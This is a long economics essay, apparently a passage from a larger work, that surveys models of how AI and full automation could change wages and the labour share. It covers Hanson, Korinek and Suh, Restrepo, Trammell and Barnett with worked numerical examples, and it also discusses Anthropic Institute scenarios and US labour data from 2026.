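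### AI agents in place of ems

Once one copy of an AI model can do a job, every copy can. A company will run another agent whenever the work is worth more than the computing costs. The condition that drives Hanson's population loop therefore already holds for AI agents, although other parts of his account change.

| | Ems in Hanson's scenario | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides to make a copy | The em and its lender | The company that runs the model |
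| Lowest price for the work | Hardware, loan payments and the em's own minimum | Chips, electricity and upkeep |
| Who receives the earnings | The em, after it repays the lender | The companies that own the model and the chips |
| What selection favours | Able people who will work for little | Models that customers pay for |

An agent draws no wage, and there is no minimum its owner must pay it. In Hanson's account, it takes many rounds of selection for wages to fall from what people will accept to bare subsistence, but the price of an agent's work can fall to the cost of computing without that selection. The developer decides how many copies to offer and at what price, as Hanson expected families of copies to do. If its model is much better than the next best, the developer can charge well above cost.

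Copying an AI agent's software is almost free, but each running copy needs chips. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, including a normal return for its owner, and runs one agent that can do a $40-an-hour job. While chips are scarce, companies will bid close to $40 an hour to use one. The agent's work then costs about as much as a person's, and the chip's owner collects most of the $38 difference. Human pay for that job falls towards $2 only as chips become plentiful.

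Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* notes that the world's supply of compute, the computing capacity available to run machine workers, doubles every few years. That is far faster than anyone could double the US railway network, so the supply of labour could outgrow the capital it works with, as in the second stage of the 100-person economy. It is also far slower than the monthly doubling in Hanson's timetable. Better software lets each chip run more agents, but matching that pace would still take a great many new chip factories.

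Physical work has a further limit, because robots have to be built. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will first direct human workers, which it argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that need no people would then take over.

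## Wages while machines do only part of the work

As long as factories need people, wages depend partly on how much of the other work machines have taken over. Economists study this stage with task-based models. Hanson's model of a moving border between human and machine jobs was an early example. In these models, output comes from many tasks, and firms assign each one to a human or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Recent versions usually treat the tasks as gross complements. For example, a tax adviser whose software fills in every form instantly still can't serve many more clients, because someone has to talk to them.

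### A workshop with many tasks

Suppose that making a table takes many equally important tasks. A person who does all of them makes one table a day, and so would a machine that could do them all. The workshop has 10 workers and 30 machines, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks. If people do only what machines can't, output is

Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

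where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use this formula in a more general form.

| Tasks machines can do | Tables a day | Wage, in tables | A machine earns | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 17.1 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 50% | 30 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 35.7 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 57% |
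| 70% | 39.5 | 1.40 | 0.85 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

As in Hanson's version, each task that machines take over makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also crowds the ten workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is larger until machines can do half the tasks, after which the second is larger.

When machines can do 75% of the tasks, 30 machines do those tasks and 10 people do the rest, so there are as many machines per task as people per task. Making machines able to do another task no longer helps, because there are no spare machines to do it. People earn what a machine earns, 56% less than at the peak, even though up to a quarter of the tasks may still require people.

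The drop is steeper when tasks depend more on each other. In Korinek and Suh's example, there are ten machines per worker and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, so they would give little warning before falling by about 85% as that share reaches about 90%.

### New tasks for people

The list of human tasks can also grow. In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) order tasks from simple to complex along a range of fixed length. Machines take over from the simple end, while inventors add new tasks at the complex end, where people have their greatest advantage over machines. Each new task replaces the simplest old one. With a fixed amount of capital, automation lowers employment and the labour share and may lower wages, whereas new tasks raise all three.

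If machines do 70% of the tasks in the workshop and new human tasks replace enough of these to lower the share to 60%, the wage rises from 1.40 tables a day to about 2.04, not counting any gain from the new tasks being better. Firms will adopt the new tasks only if a person doing them is at least 65% more productive than a machine doing the old ones, because a worker costs 1.40 tables a day and a machine 0.85.

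Acemoglu and Restrepo also let inventors choose what to work on. Automation makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent tasks for people. A chance burst of automation therefore tends to reverse itself. If automating becomes permanently easier than inventing tasks, however, employment and the labour share settle at lower levels. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines eventually do every task, much as tractors replaced horses in Leontief's comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, are relatively good at new and complex tasks.

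Their evidence is that US occupations whose share of new job titles was ten percentage points higher in 1980 grew 0.41% a year faster over the following 35 years. About 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs the economy added in that time are associated with this extra growth. This is a correlation, and growing occupations may also be more likely to generate new titles.

Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs involve much new work. They break work into much smaller pieces, such as reading a text, judging it and deciding whether to try again. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has a new job title but does only things that people did long before. On this view, a new job protects workers only if it includes some piece that machines can't do, and a machine that can do every piece can do any new job as soon as it is created. Past job titles appeared when machines could do few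 of the pieces, so their history can't show whether new jobs would protect workers if machines could do all of them.

### Automation against capital accumulation

The workshop's wage fell after the halfway point because the number of machines stayed at 30. If the owners increase that number to 150 while automation rises from 50% to 75%, the wage rises from 2.25 tables to 6.25, and labour stays scarce until machines can do 94% of the tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

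They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. The complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain has finite capacity, machines can eventually do them all. If there are always harder tasks, machines never can, and in the standard case they take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year.

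In that case, long-run wage growth depends on how this percentage compares with

(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 18%

which is how fast capital grows once machines do nearly everything. A is what a unit of capital then produces in a year, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, δ is depreciation, and η measures how much people prefer steady consumption. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow at twice that percentage, so faster automation is better for workers. Between 9% and 18%, capital can't keep up and faster automation is worse: at 12% wages grow by 12% a year, and at 15% by only 6%. Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

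In the middle range, output grows by 18% a year, faster than wages, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh's proposition gives the limit of the labour share as one, which doesn't fit their own growth rates. The thresholds are sensitive to A, the amount a unit of capital produces in a year. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, wages would collapse at any pace above 8%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. They take the 20 and 5 years in the table from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

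| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow about 2% a year, nearly as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

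With the paper's parameters, the wage starts at about 1.40 and falls to 0.50, a loss of nearly two thirds, while output growth approaches 18% a year in both AGI scenarios. In the last scenario, wages recover because capital keeps accumulating after the burst of automation ends, which makes labour scarce relative to capital again.

These simulations hold the general level of technology fixed, so they leave out any benefit to workers from faster research. They also treat all workers as identical. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most workers lose out.

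The main model makes another assumption that favours workers: everything except labour is reproducible, so capital can grow without limit. If 10% of income goes to minerals or other inputs in fixed supply, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

### When a smaller labour share means higher pay

The US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, but wages grew. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the falling share helped wages. A worker's pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker:

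w = λ × Y/L

Automation lowers the labour share (λ) and raises output per worker (Y/L), so the wage can rise or fall. Autor and Kausik prove that under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. In the workshop with three machines per worker, that share is 75%. Automation raises the wage while the actual share is above 75% and lowers it once the share is below 75%. With 15 machines per worker, the wage is highest at a labour share of 62.5%.

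For a given amount of capital, this is the same rise and fall that Korinek and Suh describe. Autor and Kausik estimate where real economies are on the curve, using data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for Japan and ten European countries since 1995. They find that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% higher wage. They attribute about 16% of US wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate slowed wage growth by about 6%.

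The theorem is more reliable than the estimate. With an elasticity of substitution close to 1, as they find for the United States, their formula for the percentage wage gain is roughly λ × ln(k) − 1, where k is capital per hour of work in dollars. But ln(k) depends on the unit, and measuring capital in thousands of dollars would reduce it by 6.9, enough to turn the estimated gain into a loss unless the rest of the fit changed a great deal. The workshop example avoids this problem because a machine and a worker do the same amount of work on any task they can both do.

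The result also holds only if technology caused the fall in the labour share. If the cause was instead firms gaining market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall along with the share, because output doesn't rise to compensate. The estimate also describes a small change from historical conditions, with capital per worker held constant, while the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model comes from a large change that capital can't keep up with. Both results can hold in the same economy, with automation raising wages for some years before lowering them.

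### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues quantify the early part of this path for the United States. They work with or for the AI company Anthropic, and their paper comes from its Anthropic Institute. They divide workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers, and all other occupations, where they assume AI does none of the work. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often firms use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new human tasks appear.

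In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and firms use it 40% of the time, so it is involved in 12% of all work. It lowers the cost of that work by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. Labour receives 60% of income at the start, so overall productivity rises by roughly

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. Output rises by more, 8.3%, because the new uses for capital lead people to invest more.

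The table compares the three scenarios with survey results. The polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected of AI by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues entered the answers into the model. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year, the labour share would be 60%, and unemployment would be 3.8%.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | US adults, median |
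| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| How often firms use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Uses that replace the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth, per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
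| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The extreme scenario would take the labour share from 60% to 45% in a few years. Korinek and colleagues note that the four-point fall in the substantial scenario is almost as large as the US decline over the four decades after 1980. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it on a tenth of those, so it was involved in about 1.4% of all work. That figure would have to nearly triple in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario, and grow about twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

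Other workers gain because the economy needs more of their work and AI can't do it. An office worker can't quickly become an electrician, so electricians stay scarce. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that a displaced cognitive worker's search for other kinds of job is only about a quarter as effective as normal. The model doesn't include robots that could do physical work, which would undo much of the 34% gain.

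The 11.5% fall in cognitive wages depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive wages would end 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, cognitive wages would end 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

The supply of capital matters just as much. Caselli and Manning show that if investors will supply any amount of capital at the old rate of return, the whole productivity gain goes to wages. If capital is slow to arrive, its owners earn a higher return and workers get less. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30% above the no-AI path with unlimited capital. It is 9.7% above that path in the central case, where a 1% higher rental price increases the supply of capital by 3%, and 9% below it if supply increases by only 1%. Korinek and colleagues chose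 a fairly strong response because investors around the world finance computing capacity and builders can add it in a year or two.

The survey answers varied widely. 52% of adults expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40% said it never would. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on work that suits it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. The outcomes in the last column are based on only the 3,259 people who answered every question the model needed. Their answers don't cover how fast capital and wages adjust, so the model uses the speeds from the substantial scenario, which partly explains why the outcomes match that scenario.

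Besides robotics, the model leaves out politics, catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial crises. It also omits the feedback in which unemployed people spend less, causing further layoffs. Everyone in an occupational group earns the same wage, and workers who change groups immediately earn the new group's wage. In reality, displaced workers who change occupation usually take a pay cut. The model also assumes that AI research doesn't speed up automation. Some of these omissions make the extreme scenario look milder than it might be, particularly for cognitive workers.

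Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects, and the estimate of how much work AI can already affect comes from usage of its own product, Claude. But the equations and assumptions are public, and anyone can change the inputs in an online version of the model.

### What an unchanged total hides

In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues point out, labour's total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI:

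0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

Labour gets 45% of an economy that is 1.32 times as large, which is about 60% of the smaller one. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who had made the same argument in a paper of his own, quotes the calculation as his central point in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026).

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a summary of that paper on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok calculates how far the labour share could fall over ten years before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. If AI raises annual growth from 2% to 5%, the share can fall from 60% to 45%. At 10% growth, it can fall to 28%. He also calculates the transfer needed to make up workers' losses under different views of AI. If growth is only 2.1% and the labour share falls to 56.6%, they need 2.7% of GDP. If growth is 10% and the share falls to 22.9%, they need 5.3%. The labour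 share falls much further in the second case, but the transfer is only about twice as large as a fraction of GDP.

The total says little about individual workers. If GDP without AI would be 100 in 2030, the extreme scenario divides income as follows.

| Income of | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive workers | 37.4 | 25.8 |
| Other workers | 22.6 | 34.0 |
| Owners of capital | 40.0 | 72.6 |
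| Total | 100.0 | 132.4 |

Cognitive workers lose 31% of their income while other workers' income rises by about half, so total labour income barely changes. All the growth beyond what would have happened without AI goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%. An office worker who loses a job and owns no shares is much poorer. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would take about 9% of GDP, and note that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

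Tabarrok accepts that these differences don't show up in the total but thinks adjustment will be easier than it is in the model. If an accountant retires and a young person chooses nursing over accounting, employment shifts between the two occupations without anyone having to retrain or lose a job. This works over a decade or more, but Tabarrok concedes that it won't do much by 2030, when almost one in five cognitive workers are already unemployed in the extreme scenario.

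The near-perfect match is also a coincidence of the chosen parameters. When capital responds only a third as strongly as in the central case, the calculation becomes 0.41 × 1.21 ≈ 0.50, and workers as a group lose about 17%. With unlimited capital, it becomes 0.49 × 1.43 ≈ 0.70, and they gain 17%. Korinek and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and capital responds slowly. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

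### US jobs, pay and the labour share in 2026

Korinek and colleagues find that AI has so far had relatively muted effects on the labour market as a whole, even though its use has grown rapidly. This is consistent with both the modest scenario and the early stage of the extreme one, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2028.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so real wages fell.

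Automation is only one possible reason for weak hiring. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who reads the same report as a sign of full employment, with employers unable to find more workers. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by heavy investment in AI. A task-based model would predict such gains while people still have to build and install the machines.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, is more worried about that investment. Data centres use enormous amounts of capital and employ very few people, and he argues that they are crowding out spending on housing and factories, which need many more workers per dollar. Wages could then grow more slowly, or fall, even if AI replaces nobody. In the workshop, this would be like spending money on machines for the automated tasks instead of tools for the workers.

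Productivity is not yet growing fast enough to suggest that the economy is being transformed. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The US labour share is at a record low, but its level depends on the measure. In nonfarm businesses it was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. That figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Another measure covers the whole economy but leaves out the self-employed. It puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). On this measure, 2026 is on track to be the first year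 below half since records began in 1929.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, gives a third measure of labor's share. By this measure, the share was 57% in 2023 and had mostly stayed between 57% and 64% since the 1950s. ITIF takes this stability as evidence that workers displaced by AI will find other jobs, as workers did after earlier inventions. Krugman, by contrast, says the share had been falling rapidly even before the AI boom, so the record lows can't all be due to AI.

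The 52.7% figure differs from the 60% that Korinek and colleagues start from mostly because the two are defined differently. Comparing them would give the misleading impression that the United States has already passed their "substantial" scenario, so only changes within a single measure are informative.

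## Wages and the labour share under full automation

As long as only people can do some of the necessary work, the scarcity of their labour can hold wages up. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that once this scarcity ends, wages settle at the value of the compute it would take to replace the worker. Wages stay above zero, but the labour share falls towards zero.

The model has two premises. The first is that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do what a person does, though the amount may be too large to be worth using. The second is that the stock of compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" also covers the energy that the machines need. The quantity of any one kind of work is then

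X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. For output to keep growing, bottleneck work must keep expanding or become ever more expensive. He suggests energy, food, logistics, science and national security as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity without holding back growth, and its price stays bounded. His examples include the arts, hospitality, design and customer support, and he suspects academic economics is supplementary too.

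Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until it became worthwhile to use compute instead. Supplementary work may stay with people indefinitely.

### What a worker is worth in compute

Suppose a workshop's output is √(S × F) tables a day, where S is the amount of sawing and F the amount of finishing. It has ten workers, each of whom can do either job. A machine needs 1 unit of compute to replace a person at sawing and 4 units at finishing.

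| Units of compute | Compute relative to human labour | Tables a day | Wage, in tables | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 40 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 360 | 9 | 100 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 3,960 | 99 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1% |

The second column compares the stock of compute with the 40 units it would take to replace all ten people at finishing. Up to that point, machines do only the sawing. As the stock grows from 10 to 40 units, all ten people work at finishing, and the additional sawing makes their work more valuable, so the wage doubles.

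Beyond 40 units, machines do some of the finishing too. One more person at finishing now frees 4 units of compute for other uses. A unit of compute adds a quarter of a table, so the person is worth exactly one table however much compute there is. In general,

Y = A × (Q + H)

wage = A × (compute needed to replace the worker)

labour share = H / (Q + H)

where A is what a unit of compute adds to output and H is the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce. People do the work in which replacing them costs the most compute. In the workshop, A is ¼ and H is 40. Compute and labour used to multiply each other's value, but now they simply add up, so more compute raises output without raising wages.

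Restrepo shows that this happens for any initial production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output. Supplementary work doesn't prevent it, because employers would switch to compute if people doing that work cost more than the compute that could replace them. People keep this work only because so many are available to do it that their pay is too low for automation to be worthwhile.

His figures also give a rough idea of how far away the limit is. He puts a person's computing power at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. On these figures, eight billion people have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. If compute doubled every two years, computers would take 26 to 46 years to match the human total, and the formula would give a labour share of 50% only at that point.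 It would take much less time if a machine worker needed far less computing power than a brain.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. Suppose that after AGI, 1% of workers left to produce things the old way, without compute. They would make 1% of what the whole workforce made before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to 1% of total wages after AGI. If total wages had been higher before AGI, this move would raise output. But a competitive economy already arranges production to get the most output, so they can't have been higher.

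This guarantee only compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, so wages can still fall as automation advances. Suppose the workshop has 360 units of compute before anyone works out how to automate finishing. Output is 60 tables and the wage is 3. When the finishing software arrives, output jumps to 100 tables and the wage drops to 1, which is twice the wage without compute but a third of what workers earned just before. Restrepo expects sudden drops like this if algorithms are the bottleneck to automation, and a smoother path, with total wages rising, if compute is the bottleneck.

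The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In the workshop with thirty hammers, the wage fell when owners rebuilt some of them as robots. Workers who left to produce things the old way would have needed hammers that the robots were using. Restrepo accepts this exception but thinks it is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of other inputs.

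### Comparative advantage and paid work

Many optimists argue that comparative advantage will always leave people with something worth doing. Maxwell Tabarrok (not the Alex Tabarrok quoted above) makes a historical case for this in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and communications exposed less skilled workers to competition from many millions of people who were better than them at every task, yet the less skilled workers' incomes rose. A brilliant engineer can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so somebody else gets the assembly-line job. The same kind of trade-off would apply to human-level AI, since its supply wouldn't be infinite or free.

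In Restrepo's model, people gain from trade with machines and keep those gains as compute grows, but the gains eventually stop growing. In a workshop with ten people and 40 units of compute, machines saw, people finish, and people earn twice what they did on their own. With 360 units, the workshop needs 50 units of finishing and the ten people can supply only 10. Machines then have to do both jobs, so the price of finishing equals the cost of having a machine do it. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory of trade never required both countries to specialise. If one is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

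The economist Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He thinks people might keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. For example, if a chip shortage capped the workshop's compute at 40 units, the labour share would stay at 50%.

A comparative advantage helps human workers only if employing them causes little trouble. In a June 2026 conversation with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that future production might be organised around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a person doing one tenth of a job in such a process might lower the speed or quality of the other nine tenths. Employers might then choose not to hire the person, even at a low wage.

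### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Whether a table a day is a decent wage depends on what it costs to live. Comparative advantage guarantees no minimum pay, as the horse and the tractor showed, and Charles Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that it doesn't guarantee as many jobs as there are people who want them either. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on subsistence wages, thinks pay could fall too low to buy enough food. His reasoning uses a production function with land in it:

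Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

where W is land, A is technology, and the exponents add up to 1. Nobody can make more land, so expanding labour and capital together brings diminishing returns.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and that machine workers and capital both multiply a thousandfold. The wage falls by only half, and doubling A would restore it. But the rent on an acre rises about 500-fold, so a worker can rent only a thousandth as much land with a day's pay as before. Raising A doesn't change this, because it raises rents and wages by the same proportion. Only technology that grows more food on less land would help. Barnett describes a similar future, in which the owners of land and energy can earn more by running AI than by growing food.

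Barnett, like Korinek, thinks competition from machines could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which he expects to be less than the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. The argument for the 100-year forecast is stronger. Barnett expects innovation to support wages for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives, but not forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument does not show when wages would fall below subsistence. The 20-year forecast depends more on machine workers multiplying faster than factories and roads. With the exponents above, 100 times as much labour and 10 times as much capital would cut wages by 68%. Even after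 such a severe fall, most full-time workers in a rich country would still earn more than bare subsistence unless food became much more expensive.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, disputes the prediction that AI will replace workers as engines replaced horses. He argues that engines were about equally superior to horses at everything, whereas an AI system might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. Machines that are much better at some tasks than others make people more productive at the rest. Even college graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution a little under 2. Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that AI's owners will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make.

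The first of these points protects workers less than Tabarrok suggests. The workshop's machines also need four times as much compute for finishing as for sawing. This unevenness doubles the wage, but the labour share still falls to 1%. Once compute is abundant enough to do every job, being relatively good at one of them sets only the level of a person's pay. The point about technology is stronger. Tabarrok credits technology and capital, more than comparative advantage, with raising wages while the workforce grew. He also accepts that high wages aren't guaranteed, and worries most about costly robots that replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

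*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on the blog of the automation company Mechanize, predicts that wages will collapse while living standards soar, because people also get income from sources such as investments. The predicted rise in living standards depends on who owns the machines or receives transfers.

### Why theory leaves the direction of wages open

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that economic theory alone can't settle whether wages rise or fall. In nearly every model, full automation raises output and lowers the labour share, but which of these has the larger effect on wages depends on the model's details.

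Wages under full automation depend partly on how much a robot costs compared with ordinary equipment. Suppose output is √(E × N), where E is equipment and N is the number of workers, human or robot. Each worker initially has 4 units of equipment and earns 1. Once robots can do everything a person does, owners build them until they earn the same return as equipment. At that point, equipment per worker equals the cost of a robot, measured in units of equipment.

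| Cost of a robot, in units of equipment | Long-run wage |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.50 |

If a robot costs 9 units, nobody builds one until capital reaches 9 units per worker, and by then the wage has risen by half. If it costs 1 unit, owners turn equipment into robots at once and the wage halves, as in Hoon's model. In Hanson's model, wages fall because the cost of robots keeps falling.

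Land and other fixed inputs also affect wages. Trammell finds that wages fall if robots are perfect substitutes for people and doubling all labour and capital less than doubles output. He thinks this effect is currently weak because only a small share of income goes to natural resources.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, if owners move capital from tools for workers into factories that need no workers. Suppose that, in the part of the economy that employs people, half of the income goes to the owners of tools and half to workers. If the return on automated factories doubles, owners withdraw three quarters of the tools, and the wage halves. Trammell concludes that wages still rise if the technology used by workers improves as fast as the automated factories, but in his equations this is true only if the owners of tools receive less than half of the income in the part of the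 economy that employs people.

Barnett commented that his own conditions for falling wages are almost the same. Trammell replied that he wasn't taking a position on how likely those conditions are, but that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett because capital could move away from human work.

### Goods that need a human

All of this assumes that buyers don't care who does the work. Restrepo treats the human touch as something that enough compute can make up for. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the world's best, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on a human. But if people pay partly to hear a human sing, no amount of compute can replace the singer. α is then infinite for that work, so his first premise fails and compute no longer caps the singer's pay.

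Trammell explains how far this could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of goods that machines make and L is the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. The taste for human work is mild. Machine goods alone can provide 10 of the 11 possible units of satisfaction, and the first bit of K is worth ten times as much as the first bit of L.

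Prices are proportional to what one more unit of each good is worth to buyers, which is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for human ones. Labour's share of spending is therefore

L·e^−L / (L·e^−L + 10K·e^−K)

With L fixed at 1, the share changes as follows.

| Machine goods, K | Value of one more machine good | Value of one more human good | Labour's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
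| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Labour's share rises down the table, even though people don't work more or perform better, because the price of machine goods falls faster than their quantity grows. These goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing. Hanson assumed that human-only jobs would keep 5% of output, whereas here the share depends on how quickly people tire of machine goods.

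Human goods are also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of any extra money on them.

Standard growth models exclude this possibility because they use a single good, output, for both consumption and investment. In such models, labour keeps a large share of income only if building machines requires labour. In Trammell's model, robots can build robots without human help, but consumers still want human singers.

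### Why the labour share might fall anyway

Trammell nevertheless expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the decline of the labour share without reversing it. One reason is that other things will be scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products. Human performers have no obvious initial advantage over minerals, since mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP, about the same as arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

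People also compete through goods such as weapons, lawyers, advertising and cybersecurity, where the aim is to have more than a rival. If everyone's supply doubles, each unit may lose about half its value, so total spending on these goods stays the same. If the example included one such good, with spending on it fixed at 1 unit of satisfaction, labour's share would never rise above 27%.

Some people may always want more capital. Trammell mentions philanthropists who want to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, and people who would pay for extra years of life. Suppose the consumer in the example also values such projects at 0.01 for each unit of capital, a thousandth of the value of the first ordinary machine good. Labour's share is then about 27% with 100 units of capital and 3.5% with 1,000. Even a very weak desire for more capital eventually outweighs the taste for human company,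 because capital keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. People with this desire would also save more, so their share of all spending would grow.

Consumers' limited time could also reduce demand for human services. People who watch a human performance give up something else they could be doing, and they give up more as the alternatives improve. Trammell thinks many rich people who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. If machine-made experiences become good enough, the price people would pay for an hour of human service could fall to zero.

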